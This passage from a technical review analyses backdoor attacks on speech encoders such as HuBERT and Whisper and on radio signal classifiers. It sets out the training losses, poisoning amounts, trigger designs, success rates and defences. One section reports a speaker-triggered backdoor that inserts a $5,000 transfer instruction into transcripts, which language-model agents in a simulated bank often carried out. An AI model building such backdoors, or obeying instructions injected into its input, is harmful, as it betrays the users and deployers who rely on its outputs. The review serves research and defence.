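Here $\hat o$ is the encoder's internal vector for a triggered recording, and $v$ is a fixed vector whose entries are all 1. Minimising $L_{\text{back}}$ makes the vectors of all triggered recordings point in the same direction, so the later layers receive almost no information about who is speaking or what they say.

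The second loss keeps the encoder useful on ordinary speech by continuing its original training. Encoders such as HuBERT learn by filling gaps. The trainer sorts short frames of audio into clusters of similar sounds, hides some of the frames, and trains the network to predict the cluster $z_t$ of each hidden frame:

$$L_{\text{benign}}=-\sum_{t\in M}\log p(z_t\mid\tilde X,t).$$

$\tilde X$ is the recording with gaps, and $M$ is the set of hidden frames. The printed version lacks the minus sign. Developers often keep the clusters private, so the attacker makes new ones by running k-means on the published encoder's output. Yun and colleagues found that these work about as well as the originals.

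The attack used about 115 hours of speech that was not in the original training data. Each batch contained 32 clean recordings and a triggered copy of each, and one pass through the data was enough. With a quarter of the data, the attack mostly failed, and the word error rate was only 25.4% when the trigger was present.

The choice of layer matters because some developers use only the encoder's last layer and others use a weighted mix of all of them. When Yun and colleagues attacked the last layer, the earlier ones still contained useful information, and speaker identification remained 74.3% accurate with the trigger playing. Attacking the fourth layer damaged every layer after it and cut the accuracy to 0.7%. However, an attack on the third layer had little effect on most tasks, and Yun and colleagues do not explain why.

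The table gives the results for HuBERT when the trigger is a siren played at a random position and at a tenth of the speech's power. Higher is worse for the four error rates.

| Task and measure | Clean encoder | Clean encoder, siren | Backdoored encoder | Backdoored encoder, siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate | 11.4% | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Phoneme recognition, error rate | 5.6% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
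| Speaker verification, equal error rate | 5.8% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |
| Deciding who speaks when, error rate | 6.3% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% |
| Keyword recognition, accuracy | 95.7% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Intent recognition, accuracy | 98.1% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Emotion recognition, accuracy | 62.0% | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
| Speaker identification, accuracy | 81.9% | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
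| Translation into German, BLEU score | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |

Without the siren, the backdoored encoder works almost normally except in speaker identification, where it loses 5 points. An encoder backdoored with a dog bark as the trigger loses nearly 12. A developer who compared either encoder with the original on that task might notice the drop. Results on WavLM were similar, and the four triggers (siren, bark, flute and oboe) all gave word error rates of at least 96%.

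Sirens and barking dogs, like rain, are common enough to expose a backdoor by accident. An attacker can instead use two sounds in a particular order as the trigger. When Yun and colleagues played a beep followed by a bark, the word error rate rose to 81.9%, compared with 11.9% for the beep alone, 14.9% for the bark alone and 12.5% for the bark followed by the beep.

Fine-pruning, which removes neurons, lowered the word error rate on triggered audio to 37.3% when 60% of neurons were removed, but it more than doubled the rate on clean audio, to 23.4%. Deleting some of the input frames was worse, because it ruined clean transcripts without weakening the attack.

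### A person's ordinary voice as the trigger

Earlier timbre attacks required the attacker to convert speech into another voice before playing it. *You Are the Trigger* removes this step by training the model to respond to a particular person's natural voice. The attacker must control the fine-tuning but needs no access to the system afterwards, because the victim activates the backdoor by talking.

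This works because a speech recogniser retains information it doesn't need. A simple linear classifier could distinguish the target speaker from others with about 98% accuracy using vectors from Whisper's last encoder layer. The attack makes this information more prominent and then connects it to an output. In the first phase, the attacker trains the recogniser on 251 speakers with an additional loss for identifying them:

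$$L=L_{\text{text}}+0.3\,L_{\text{speaker}}.$$

In the second, the attacker fine-tunes the model on 20 minutes of the target's speech with altered transcripts, repeated 12 times and mixed with correctly transcribed speech by other people. Two of the 20 minutes are real recordings, and a voice-cloning program produces the other 18.

The main target was the actor Judi Dench, whose voice was meant to make the model write "I am hacked". The researchers tested the attack on 190 real clips from recording sessions they had not used in training.

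| Model | Attack success rate | False alarms, other celebrities | False alarms, FLEURS | Word error rate on FLEURS, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.7%, 13.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.2%, 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 5.9%, 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% | 9.9%, 26.3% |

Both Qwen models output the attacker's phrase for roughly a fifth or a quarter of the recordings in FLEURS, a speech collection that was not used in the attack's training, so anyone who tested them on it would discover the backdoor. The backdoor was much less noticeable in Parakeet.

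Judi Dench was also the easiest of the five targets. On Whisper-medium, the success rates for the other four ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%, and the average for all five was 64.5%. The headline claim of "as little as two minutes" of real audio also needs qualifying, because those two minutes alone gave a success rate of 72.6% for Judi Dench, and the 18 minutes of cloned speech raised it to 90.2%. Using four or six minutes of real audio made almost no further difference.

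With Naomi Watts as the target speaker, 10.9% of clips from the speakers whose voices were closest to hers also set off the backdoor in Whisper-medium. With Judi Dench as the target, added noise reduced the attack's success rate to 81.4% and mild echoes reduced it to 83.5%. Telephone-quality sound reduced it to 53.2%, but the standard deviation over three training runs was 49 points, so the attack must have worked in some runs and largely failed in others.

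#### Reversing a sentence or adding an instruction

A model can write a fixed phrase without using what the person said. The researchers also trained Whisper to transcribe the target correctly except for adding or removing a "not". Only one or two tokens in each example differ from the true transcript, so they gave errors on those tokens 50 times the normal weight. The attack succeeded on 35.0% of suitable clips, compared with 12.6% without the first training phase. It also made Whisper less accurate overall, raising the word error rate on FLEURS from 6.7% to 19.7%.

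In a third attack, the model ended its transcripts of the target's speech with an instruction to transfer $5,000. Whisper-medium did this for 93.2% of the target's clips. The researchers gave the transcripts to four language-model agents with access to a simulated bank. Claude Opus made the transfer for 82.3% of them, Claude Sonnet for 70.8%, GPT-4o for 57.3% and Claude Haiku for 47.9%. The highest rate was 94.8%, for GPT-4o with transcripts from Qwen, although the abstract gives a maximum of 87.5%. These rates count only transcripts that contained the instruction, so with Whisper and Opus together, about 77% of the target's clips would lead to a transfer.

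The agents had little basis for rejecting the instruction, because it arrived in the user's own message. An agent that asked for confirmation before moving money could prevent this attack regardless of the trigger. Only the trigger is invisible in transcripts, although the paper describes the attack itself that way. A user who read the transcript would see the request for a transfer.

Voice anonymisation, which disguises the speaker before recognition, reduced the attack's success rate for two targets on Whisper-medium to 7.3% or less. When the attacker had prepared for this defence during training, the rate rose to between 52.6% and 99.1%. One of the two anonymisation methods generates new speech in a different voice. A model that still responds to this speech may have learned to recognise anonymised speech in general. The published comparison gives no false-alarm rate for other people's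 anonymised speech, which would help test this.

### What survives further training

Developers usually fine-tune a model for their own needs without suspecting a backdoor. Fine-tuning can still remove one, even if the new data do not contain the trigger, because it changes the parameters that the backdoor depends on. The effect of fine-tuning on speaker-activated backdoors depended heavily on the model.

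| Model and target | Success rate before retraining | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the target | After VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

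Further training Whisper on any of the three clean datasets almost completely removed the backdoor, so the attack mainly threatens people who use the downloaded model unchanged. For Qwen, only training on correctly labelled speech from the target removed the backdoor in both cases, and a developer who doesn't know who the target is cannot deliberately choose that data.

FAB was more persistent and survived the standard procedure for adapting HuBERT to transcription, which uses 10 hours of labelled speech and 25,000 updates. Yun and colleagues then retrained the whole network with about 12.8 times as much computation. With at least 80 hours of labelled speech, the word error rate on triggered audio fell below 20%. When the attacker used twice as much audio to create the backdoor, some of its effect survived retraining on up to 60 hours of speech, but not on much more. The defence requires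 a lot of computation, and for tasks other than transcription developers rarely have that much labelled speech or retrain the entire encoder.

Researchers ran all these experiments in laboratories, on models they had backdoored themselves. The vehicle in the Whisper study was hypothetical, and the bank transfers were simulated. The results are therefore not evidence that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a commercial speech product.

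## Backdoors in radio signal classifiers

The first backdoor attack on a radio classifier, which Davaslioglu and Sagduyu described in 2019, uses a rotation as its trigger. The attacker turns every IQ sample $z$ in an example by the same angle $\theta$:

$$T(z)=e^{i\theta}z.$$

Take QPSK, a scheme that sends two bits at a time as one of the four points $1+i$, $-1+i$, $-1-i$ and $1-i$. Engineers call such a set of points a constellation. Turning $1+i$ by 90 degrees gives $i(1+i)=-1+i$, which is another point in the set. Every point moves round one place, so the constellation looks unchanged. (The matrix in the paper turns points clockwise, which gives $1-i$ instead, also a valid point.)

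A trigger this well hidden would not work, however, because the classifier could not learn to detect it. If the data are random, rotating a QPSK signal by 90 degrees produces a QPSK signal carrying different data. The same is true of 16QAM, whose 16 points form a square grid. The attacker needs an angle that moves points off the original constellation. Rotating $1+i$ by 20 degrees, for example, gives about $0.60+1.28i$, which is not a QPSK point.

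Adding a phase shift of $\theta$ can work as an attack only if the recordings' original phases are at least partly consistent. If the phases were uniformly random, the shift would not change the statistics of the data. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's data seem to have had partly consistent phases, since their classifier became much less accurate when they rotated the examples at random as a defence.

The experiments used only two of the 11 modulation types in the public dataset, 16QAM and 8PSK (eight equally spaced phases). The attacker rotated some of the 16QAM examples and relabelled them as 8PSK, without needing to know the network or the channel. With 100 poisoned examples, reported as 10% of the samples, the attack success rate was above 90% at every signal-to-noise ratio from −20 to 18 decibels. Even with 400 poisoned examples, clean accuracy stayed very close to that of an unpoisoned classifier.

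Researchers disagree about how easy a rotation is to detect. *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (2021) calls the attack stealthy and notes that the amplitude stays the same. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu add that a small rotation barely changes the signal-to-noise ratio or the peak-to-average power ratio. The designers of the next attack argue that rotated samples look very different from normal ones in the complex plane, so existing outlier detectors could easily remove them, but they don't report running such a detector. Whether one would succeed depends on the angle and on whether it has the constellation's correct orientation as a reference.

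### Training the trigger with the classifier

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack on RF Signal Classification*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2023) developed a trigger that they hoped would be harder to detect. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) extended the work for a journal in *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger*. Most of the team had also worked on Shi and colleagues' bird-chirp attack, and here too the attacker optimises the trigger and the model together.

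This attack requires outsourced training. The attacker might be an employee of a company that trains models for its customers. The attacker also needs malware on the customer's receiver to add the trigger to the IQ samples after they arrive. An attacker with that much access might not need a backdoor, as with an attacker inside a speech service.

The trigger $\delta$ is a short list of IQ values, which the attacker adds to at most 10% of the samples in a segment. The attacker draws the initial values from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same variance as the clean data. Only the trigger's mean and variance match the signal's, although the two papers say the distributions are the same. QPSK samples, for instance, cluster around four points, unlike normally distributed values. Adding an independent trigger also doubles the variance of the altered samples, from $\sigma^2$ to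 $2\sigma^2$, so the unoptimised trigger is not well hidden.

The attacker then minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} L(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{x\in P}\Big[\alpha\,L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y_t)+\beta\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathrm{norm}(x+\delta),\,\mathrm{norm}(x)\big)\Big].$$

$P$ is the set of poisoned segments, and $x+\delta$ is $x$ with the trigger added at the attacker's chosen positions. The function $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the data so the same formula works for signals of different strengths. In each pass through the data, the attacker first adjusts $\delta$ to reduce the second sum, then adjusts the network to reduce both. The term with $\beta$ keeps the trigger small.

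Adding that term reduced the trigger's power from 0.8 to 0.9 times that of the signal to about 0.01 times in modulation classification, and from 1.6 to 1.8 times to about 0.002 times in fingerprinting. The attack success rate stayed above 99% either way, so the attack did not require the stronger trigger.

#### Datasets and results

| | Modulation classification | RF fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
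| Classes | 24 modulation types | 16 transmitters of the same model |
| Segments | 98,304 | 2,500,800 |
| IQ samples per segment | 1,024 | 128 |
| Recording conditions | Signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB | One receiver, 2 feet from the transmitter |
| Network | ResNet with five residual stacks | Two convolutional and two fully connected layers |
| Accuracy without a backdoor | 92.50% | 98.19% |

The researchers tested the trigger at the start of the segment, at regular intervals, or at random positions. They poisoned up to 10% of the training data. The journal version adds an attack that leaves the labels unchanged. In the table below, "error" is the normalised error, roughly the trigger's power divided by the signal's.

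| Task and trigger positions | Attack success rate, labels changed | Clean accuracy | Error | Attack success rate, labels kept | Clean accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulation, start | 100% | 92.54% | 0.012 | 99.54% | 93.48% | 0.091 |
| Modulation, regular | 100% | 92.12% | 0.011 | 100% | 92.61% | 0.084 |
| Modulation, random | 100% | 92.54% | 0.011 | 100% | 93.40% | 0.087 |
| Fingerprinting, start | 99.28% | 97.66% | 0.0024 | 99.80% | 98.08% | 0.069 |
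| Fingerprinting, regular | 99.55% | 98.56% | 0.0018 | 99.96% | 98.32% | 0.066 |
| Fingerprinting, random | 99.61% | 98.32% | 0.0011 | 100% | 97.74% | 0.062 |

(The journal's table gives the last error with changed labels as 0.011, but its own chart and the conference paper both have 0.0011.)

These are averages over several target labels. When the attack changed labels, the researchers used every class as the target in turn, and when it left labels unchanged, they picked three classes at random. According to the abstract, the attack success rate was above 99.2%, clean accuracy fell by less than 0.6% and the error was below 0.091. The largest fall in clean accuracy was 0.53 percentage points, in fingerprinting with the trigger at the start. The 0.091 comes from the attack with unchanged labels, and the error was never above 0.012 when the attacker could change them.

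The attack also worked with much less poisoning. For modulation classification, poisoning 1.4% of the training data was enough whether or not the labels were changed. For fingerprinting, 1.4% was enough with changed labels and 4% with unchanged labels. With changed labels, it was enough to alter 6% of the samples in a segment, about 60 of 1,024 or 8 of 128.

The three arrangements worked about equally well. Tang and colleagues attribute this to convolutional networks being poor at capturing the order of events in time. A simpler explanation is that the malware always adds the trigger at the positions used in training. The algorithm takes a fixed list of positions, so even the "random" arrangement seems to be one random choice that the attacker reuses. This attacker controls the trigger's timing, unlike someone playing a sound into a room.

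#### Leaving the labels alone

To attack without changing labels, Tang and colleagues replace the loss on triggered segments with its reciprocal,

$$\frac{1}{L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)},$$

where $y$ is the true label. Minimising this makes $L$ large, so training pushes triggered signals away from the correct answer. The formula doesn't mention the target label, and the paper doesn't explain what makes a network with 24 possible answers choose that one.

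The attack is also clean-label only in a narrow sense. The stored labels are correct, so inspecting the dataset reveals nothing wrong with them, but the attacker's training program treats the labels of triggered segments as wrong. If the customer trained a new model on the same data with an ordinary loss, the model would probably have no backdoor. In the clean-label audio attack FlowMur, by contrast, the poisoned files alone are enough to create one.

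During training, the attacker also adds a second perturbation, $\eta$, to the poisoned segments. To blur the features of the original class so that the network relies more on the trigger, the attacker adjusts $\eta$ to bring the network's output closer to equal probabilities for all classes. In modulation classification, the size penalty alone gave an error of about 0.3 and an attack success rate of about 96%. Adding $\eta$ reduced the error to 0.091 or less and raised the success rate to nearly 100%. The improvement is surprising because no entry of $\eta$ can exceed a thousandth of the signal's typical size, which puts its power about 60 decibels below the signal's and 30 decibels below the noise in that dataset.

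### Stealth when nobody is listening

The normalised error compares a clean segment $x$ with the same segment after the attacker has added the trigger, $x'$:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-x'_i)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average of the clean segment. The numerator measures the trigger, and the denominator measures how much the clean signal varies. IQ samples usually average close to zero, so the denominator is close to the signal's energy, and $E$ is close to the trigger's power divided by the signal's. In decibels, the largest error is $10\log_{10}(0.091)\approx-10.4$. With changed labels, the errors range from −19.2 to −29.6 decibels.

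Tang and colleagues consider a trigger stealthy if $E$ is below 1, because it then falls inside the distribution of clean signals. This threshold is very generous, since a trigger at $E=1$ has as much power as the signal itself.

The average also understates how strong the trigger is in the samples it alters, because $E$ divides by the energy of all the samples and the attacker alters at most a tenth of them. In the altered samples, the ratio is at least $0.091/0.1=0.91$, so the trigger is almost as strong as the signal. For the largest error with changed labels, the same calculation gives 0.12, or −9.2 decibels.

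At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, the noise in the modulation data has a thousandth of the signal's power. The trigger with $E=0.091$ has 91 times the power of the noise when averaged over the segment, and about 900 times at the altered positions. An audio trigger with this much power relative to the background would be loud.

People don't listen to IQ samples and rarely look at them. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu point out that noise and channel effects vary so much that finding a small phase shift by hand is often infeasible. Programs do the checking instead, so whether a radio trigger is stealthy depends on the program. A power meter would not detect a phase shift. It would also have trouble detecting Tang and colleagues' strongest trigger, which raises the average power by only about 0.4 decibels if it is uncorrelated with the signal. A program that examined each sample separately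 would be more likely to detect that a few are abnormal.

Errors in the decoded message might also alert the owner to the trigger. Suppose each IQ sample represents one transmitted point, and the trigger has 12% of the signal's power at the altered positions. It then typically moves a point by $\sqrt{0.12}\approx0.35$ times the signal's typical amplitude. In QPSK, the shifted point would usually still be closest to the correct point. In 64QAM, which has 64 points in a square grid, half the distance between neighbours is only 0.15 times the typical amplitude, so the receiver would often decode the wrong data. However, malware could avoid causing these errors by altering only the copy of the signal that goes to the classifier.

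A defender can also check whether the training labels fit the signals. Older modulation classifiers use statistics such as

$$C=\mathbb{E}|z|^4-\big|\mathbb{E}z^2\big|^2-2\big(\mathbb{E}|z|^2\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the samples. For noiseless points with an average power of 1, $C$ is −1 for 8PSK, −0.68 for 16QAM and −2 for BPSK, which switches between two opposite phases. Rotating the signal doesn't change any of the three terms. A rotated 16QAM example that the attacker has labelled 8PSK therefore still has a value near −0.68, which contradicts its label. With only 128 samples the estimate is rough, but a defender could average over many examples.

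*Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, by Huang, Liu and Wang, argues that such statistics are particularly effective against rotation attacks for this reason. But the statistics detect the wrong label rather than the rotation, so they would be just as useful against any other attack that relabels one modulation type as another. Huang, Liu and Wang therefore keep the labels correct.

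### Poisoned examples without the trigger

In their example, the attacker wants the classifier to mistake 8PSK for BPSK. The trigger $t$ is a short burst of random values, which the attacker adds at a random position in an 8PSK example $y_s$. The attacker then takes a correctly labelled BPSK example $y_b$ and looks for a tiny change $p$ that makes the two look alike to the network:

$$\min_p\;\big\|h(y_s+t)-h(y_b+p)\big\|^2,\qquad |p_i|\le 0.0001.$$

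Here $h$ is the network's internal representation of a signal. The attacker puts only $y_b+p$ into the training set. This signal still looks like BPSK in the complex plane, its label is correct, and it doesn't contain the trigger.

When the victim trains on these examples, the classifier learns to associate that region of its internal representation with BPSK. An 8PSK signal with the trigger falls in the same region, so the classifier labels it BPSK. To activate the backdoor, the attacker transmits $t$ while someone else transmits 8PSK.

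This concealment requires the attacker to know $h$. Huang, Liu and Wang assume that the receiver uses a particular pre-trained network, VT-CNN2, which the victim then fine-tunes. A victim who trained a different network from scratch would have a different internal representation, and the poisoned examples might fail to match. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's attacker does not need to know $h$.

The attack also needs a lot of poisoned data. At each signal-to-noise ratio, the training set had 250 clean 8PSK examples, 150 clean BPSK examples and 100 poisoned ones, so the attacker had altered 40% of the target class and 20% of the total. A trigger 40 samples long, almost a third of the example, gave an attack success rate close to 100% at every signal-to-noise ratio. Shorter triggers worked less well, and Huang, Liu and Wang say an attacker would usually need more than 25 samples.

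The paper does not give the trigger's strength. It describes the trigger's values as uniformly distributed in one place and normally distributed in another, with no scale. A trigger much stronger than both the signal and the noise would work at any noise level, but a receiver would also easily notice it when the attacker transmitted it. The trigger may therefore not be as well hidden as the training examples.

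### Where to put the trigger

Other attacks differ mainly in how the attacker chooses which part of the signal to alter. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) summarises several. In one from 2023, the attacker adds weak random noise to IQ samples at random locations. This requires no analysis of the signal, but it doesn't target the parts that matter most to the classifier.

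A 2024 attack hides the trigger in the signal's wavelet transform and leaves the labels correct. A wavelet transform separates slow changes in a signal from fast ones. The simplest version replaces each pair of neighbouring samples, $a$ and $b$, with their average, $(a+b)/2$, and half their difference, $(a-b)/2$, then does the same to the averages. Slightly changing only some of the differences leaves the signal's overall shape intact. Hiding the trigger this way is a form of steganography, which means concealing information in an ordinary-looking file.

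An attacker can also use explanation methods, which developers normally use to find which parts of an input influenced a model's answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied them to transmitter identification in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting*. They used an explanation method to choose the trigger's positions and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, to help choose the values. Their attacker doesn't control the training or have access to the model's gradients, which makes the setting considerably more realistic than Tang and colleagues'. They tested several network designs on four datasets covering Wi-Fi and LoRa, a long-range protocol for low-power devices. They also tested classifiers that take a time-frequency representation instead of IQ samples.

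Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, brought the idea to modulation classification in a paper posted in March 2026. They simulated OFDM signals, which carry data on many neighbouring frequencies at once. Each OFDM symbol has 640 samples, which they divide into 10 or 20 windows. To measure how much a window matters, they replace a random selection of the other windows with windows from other signals, then compare the classifier's score for the target label with and without the window in question. They average this difference over 100 random selections:

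$$\phi_l=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{v=1}^{100}\Big[f_{y_t}\big(s^{(v)}\text{ with window }l\big)-f_{y_t}\big(s^{(v)}\text{ without window }l\big)\Big].$$

This approximates a Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing credit among contributors. The attacker puts the trigger in the window with the highest average score. Before comparing the windows, the attacker rotates each one so that its average phase is zero, because otherwise the method might pick a window based on an arbitrary phase offset.

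The trigger's values come from the target class. The attacker takes the median of that class's windows, $\mu$, and the direction in which they vary most, $p$, then mixes the two:

$$t=a\,\frac{\lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)p}{\|\lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)p\|}.$$

The number $a$ sets the strength, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture. The attacker adds $t$ to some of the training signals before transmission and changes their labels.

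Salmi and Bogucka describe an attacker who has only the training data and knows nothing about the victim's model. But the formula for $\phi_l$ uses scores from a trained classifier, so the attacker would have to train a stand-in first. The attack worked about equally well on three types of network, which suggests that the stand-in doesn't need to match the victim's model closely.

| Attack | Control over training | Action needed to activate the backdoor |
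|---|---|---|
| Phase rotation | Alters and relabels some examples | Rotate a signal before sending it |
| Tang and colleagues, labels changed | Runs the training and changes labels | Use malware to alter samples inside the receiver |
| Tang and colleagues, labels kept | Runs the training | Use malware to alter samples inside the receiver |
| Hidden attack | Alters examples of the target class and knows the pre-trained network | Transmit the trigger on top of another signal |
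| Explanation-guided, modulation | Alters signals before transmission and relabels them | Add the trigger to a signal before sending it |

In the attacks that involve the least control over training, the attacker needs some control over a transmission. The transmitter hardware and the channel can then change the trigger.

### How noise affects success

Salmi and Bogucka compared their explanation-guided attack with two earlier ones at the same poisoning level. One adds noise at random locations. The other, from 2024, uses two linearly independent random patterns, one for I and one for Q. The table gives attack success rates against a convolutional network.

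| Signal-to-noise ratio | Random locations | Two random patterns | Explanation-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

The explanation method has an advantage over two random patterns at low signal-to-noise ratios, but not when the signal is clear. Salmi and Bogucka's explanation is that the trigger targets the most vulnerable part of the signal even when noise corrupts it.

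That explanation is hard to reconcile with how weak the trigger is. At the highest setting, the trigger is 15 decibels weaker than the signal in its window, so it has about 3.2% of the signal's power there. According to the paper, the attack alters about 4% of the samples, so the trigger has only 0.13% of the signal's power overall. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −16 decibels, the noise has 40 times the power of the signal and therefore about 31,000 times that of the trigger. Each example has 14 symbols with 512 useful samples each, or 7,168 samples. Even an ideal detector that combined all of them would have a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 0.23 for the trigger, too low to detect it reliably.

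More likely, the backdoored classifier gives the target label to many very noisy signals whether or not they contain the trigger. Clean accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because with 11 equally common modulation types, a classifier that always gives the same answer is right 9% of the time, the same as one that guesses at random. Salmi and Bogucka did not report how often untriggered signals received the target label at each noise level, which would have tested this explanation.

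The same doubt applies to the success rate above 90% that Davaslioglu and Sagduyu report at −20 decibels, where the noise has 100 times the power of the signal. With two classes, a classifier that labels every signal "8PSK" has a clean accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing, and an attack success rate of 100%. Huang, Liu and Wang's classifier was reliable on clean signals only above about −5 decibels, so their results below that level are also weak evidence.

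In their other paper, Salmi and Bogucka re-ran the rotation attack in a simulation with 11 modulation types. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels, the attack needed to poison 12% of the data to reach a success rate of about 95%. With 5% of the data poisoned, its success rate fell below 80% at low signal-to-noise ratios. This does not contradict the original result, which used twice that poisoning rate and an easier task with only two classes. But it suggests that the original figure is a poor guide to how the attack would perform on a classifier with more classes.

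Tang and colleagues tested modulation classification only at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels. At 10 decibels, the noise would have a tenth of the signal's power. That is slightly more than the average power of their strongest trigger and about eight times that of the triggers used with changed labels. A network might still detect the triggers by combining many samples, especially since they are concentrated in a few positions, but the 100% success rate may not hold.

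### From public datasets to real receivers

The rotation attack and the hidden attack use a synthetic dataset, and Salmi and Bogucka also simulated their signals. Software that generates such data simulates noise and fading with standard formulas. A real receiver also picks up other transmitters, and it often corrects the phase and frequency of a signal before classifying it. Phase correction could remove a rotation trigger, or turn it into a rotation that maps the constellation onto itself, which the classifier cannot detect.

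The two-class tests are also limited because any mistake on a triggered signal counts as a success, whereas in a system with 11 or 24 classes the trigger has to produce one particular mistake. Tang and colleagues provide stronger evidence here because they used 24 modulation types and 16 transmitters.

Their recordings also came from real radios, though in easy conditions. The malware adds the trigger after reception, so walls and distance can't weaken it, and the trigger should work similarly outside the laboratory. The clean accuracy there is less certain, because the researchers trained on 80% of the segments and tested on the other 20%, and every fingerprinting segment came from the same receiver at the same short distance. If the owner had to retrain the model for another receiver or location, that might weaken or remove the backdoor.

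An attacker also needs a way to reach the training data. Salmi and Bogucka argue that altering a stored dataset is often impractical, because security monitoring may detect the intrusion and the owner may restore a clean copy. The owner may also have rescaled the samples, which makes it harder to insert a trigger of the right size. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu instead describe an attacker who poisons a public or crowdsourced dataset before anyone downloads it, which avoids breaking into the victim's system. This is more plausible for a new dataset than for a well-known one, whose users could compare their files with older copies.

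## Triggers sent through transmitters and radio channels

An attacker who adds a trigger to stored IQ samples controls the exact values the classifier receives. A transmitted trigger passes through an amplifier, the air and a receiver, each of which changes it.

Suppose a legitimate radio sends a signal $s$ while the attacker's radio sends a trigger $t$. Once the receiver has matched its timing and frequency to the legitimate signal, its samples are

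$$y[n]=\sum_l h[l]\,s[n-l]\;+\;e^{2\pi i\Delta n}\sum_l h_t[l]\,t[n-l-\tau]\;+\;w[n].$$

The equation has the same form as the one for speech and a loudspeaker, with separate channels $h$ and $h_t$, a delay $\tau$ and noise $w$. Each $h[l]$ or $h_t[l]$ is now a complex number that sets the strength and phase of a copy arriving $l$ samples late. The trigger also has a frequency error $\Delta$, in cycles per sample.

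The channel $h_t$ changes the trigger's strength and phase unpredictably. In Rayleigh fading, a common model, many reflections add up at random and the received power varies widely. If the signal and the trigger fade independently in this way, the trigger is at least 10 decibels weaker relative to the signal than the attacker planned about 9% of the time, and at least 10 decibels stronger equally often. When reflections arrive at different times, copies of the trigger overlap and distort it, as echoes do in a room.

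The delay moves the trigger to a position where the model may not have learned to recognize it. The frequency error arises because every radio has its own oscillator. If two oscillators differ by 10 parts per million at 2.4 GHz, their frequencies are 24 kHz apart. At a million samples per second, the trigger's phase then rotates by almost 9 degrees per sample and completes a full rotation in about 42 samples. The receiver corrects this error for the legitimate signal but normally doesn't correct it for the trigger.

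The transmitter's amplifier distorts the signal before it reaches the radio channel. An amplifier has a maximum output amplitude $A$, and in a simple model it clips anything larger to $A$. How much of the trigger survives therefore depends on the signal it is added to. For example, adding $0.05A$ to a sample of $0.5A$ gives $0.55A$, but adding it to a sample of $0.98A$ gives only $A$, an increase of $0.02A$.

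An attacker who controls the transmitter has an easier task because the signal and trigger share one channel, as in pre-mixed playback of audio, and the receiver's corrections apply to both. A rotation trigger works especially well because the channel $h$ doesn't distort a rotation of the signal $s$: $h*(e^{i\theta}s)=e^{i\theta}(h*s)$. The channel does, however, add an unknown phase of its own.

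### A trigger made with a power amplifier

Salmi and Bogucka use amplifier clipping in their physical backdoor attack on modulation classification, which they presented at a conference in 2025. They chose OFDM signals, whose many subcarriers occasionally add up to high peaks. The attacker controls the transmitter while it sends the training signals. In some OFDM symbols, the attacker finds samples whose amplitude is within 10% of $A$ and raises them just past it, so that the amplifier clips them. The receiver records these symbols along with the ordinary ones, and the trigger enters the dataset without anyone editing the stored samples. (The printed formula adds a real number to each complex sample, which would lower some amplitudes. Presumably the attacker is meant to lengthen each sample in its own direction.)

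The attacker also has to change the labels, and Salmi and Bogucka don't explain how someone with access only to the transmitter would do that. They also describe the attacker as training the model, but such an attacker could alter the stored data directly and would not need the amplifier.

Clipping also contributes very little to the trigger. The amplifier removes only the small excess above $A$, so almost all of the difference between a poisoned symbol and a clean one comes from the attacker's boost.

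To activate the backdoor, the attacker measures the amplifier's response to various signals, trains a network to imitate it, and uses that network to estimate the trigger. The attacker then transmits the estimate while someone else is transmitting. In the experiment, however, Salmi and Bogucka simply add the estimate $\hat\xi$ to the test signal:

$$x^*=x+\hat\xi.$$

This leaves out the trigger's channel, delay and frequency error. The stated justification is that Davaslioglu and Sagduyu showed that fading does not affect triggers. But their trigger was a rotation of the whole signal, which a channel preserves, so the result does not apply to a trigger sent as a separate waveform from another antenna.

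The "physical" experiment simulated the amplifier, channel and receiver entirely in software. It used 10,000 symbols of 160 samples each, 11 modulation types and signal-to-noise ratios from −8 to 18 decibels. The simulated receiver was designed to cancel clipping distortion before classification.

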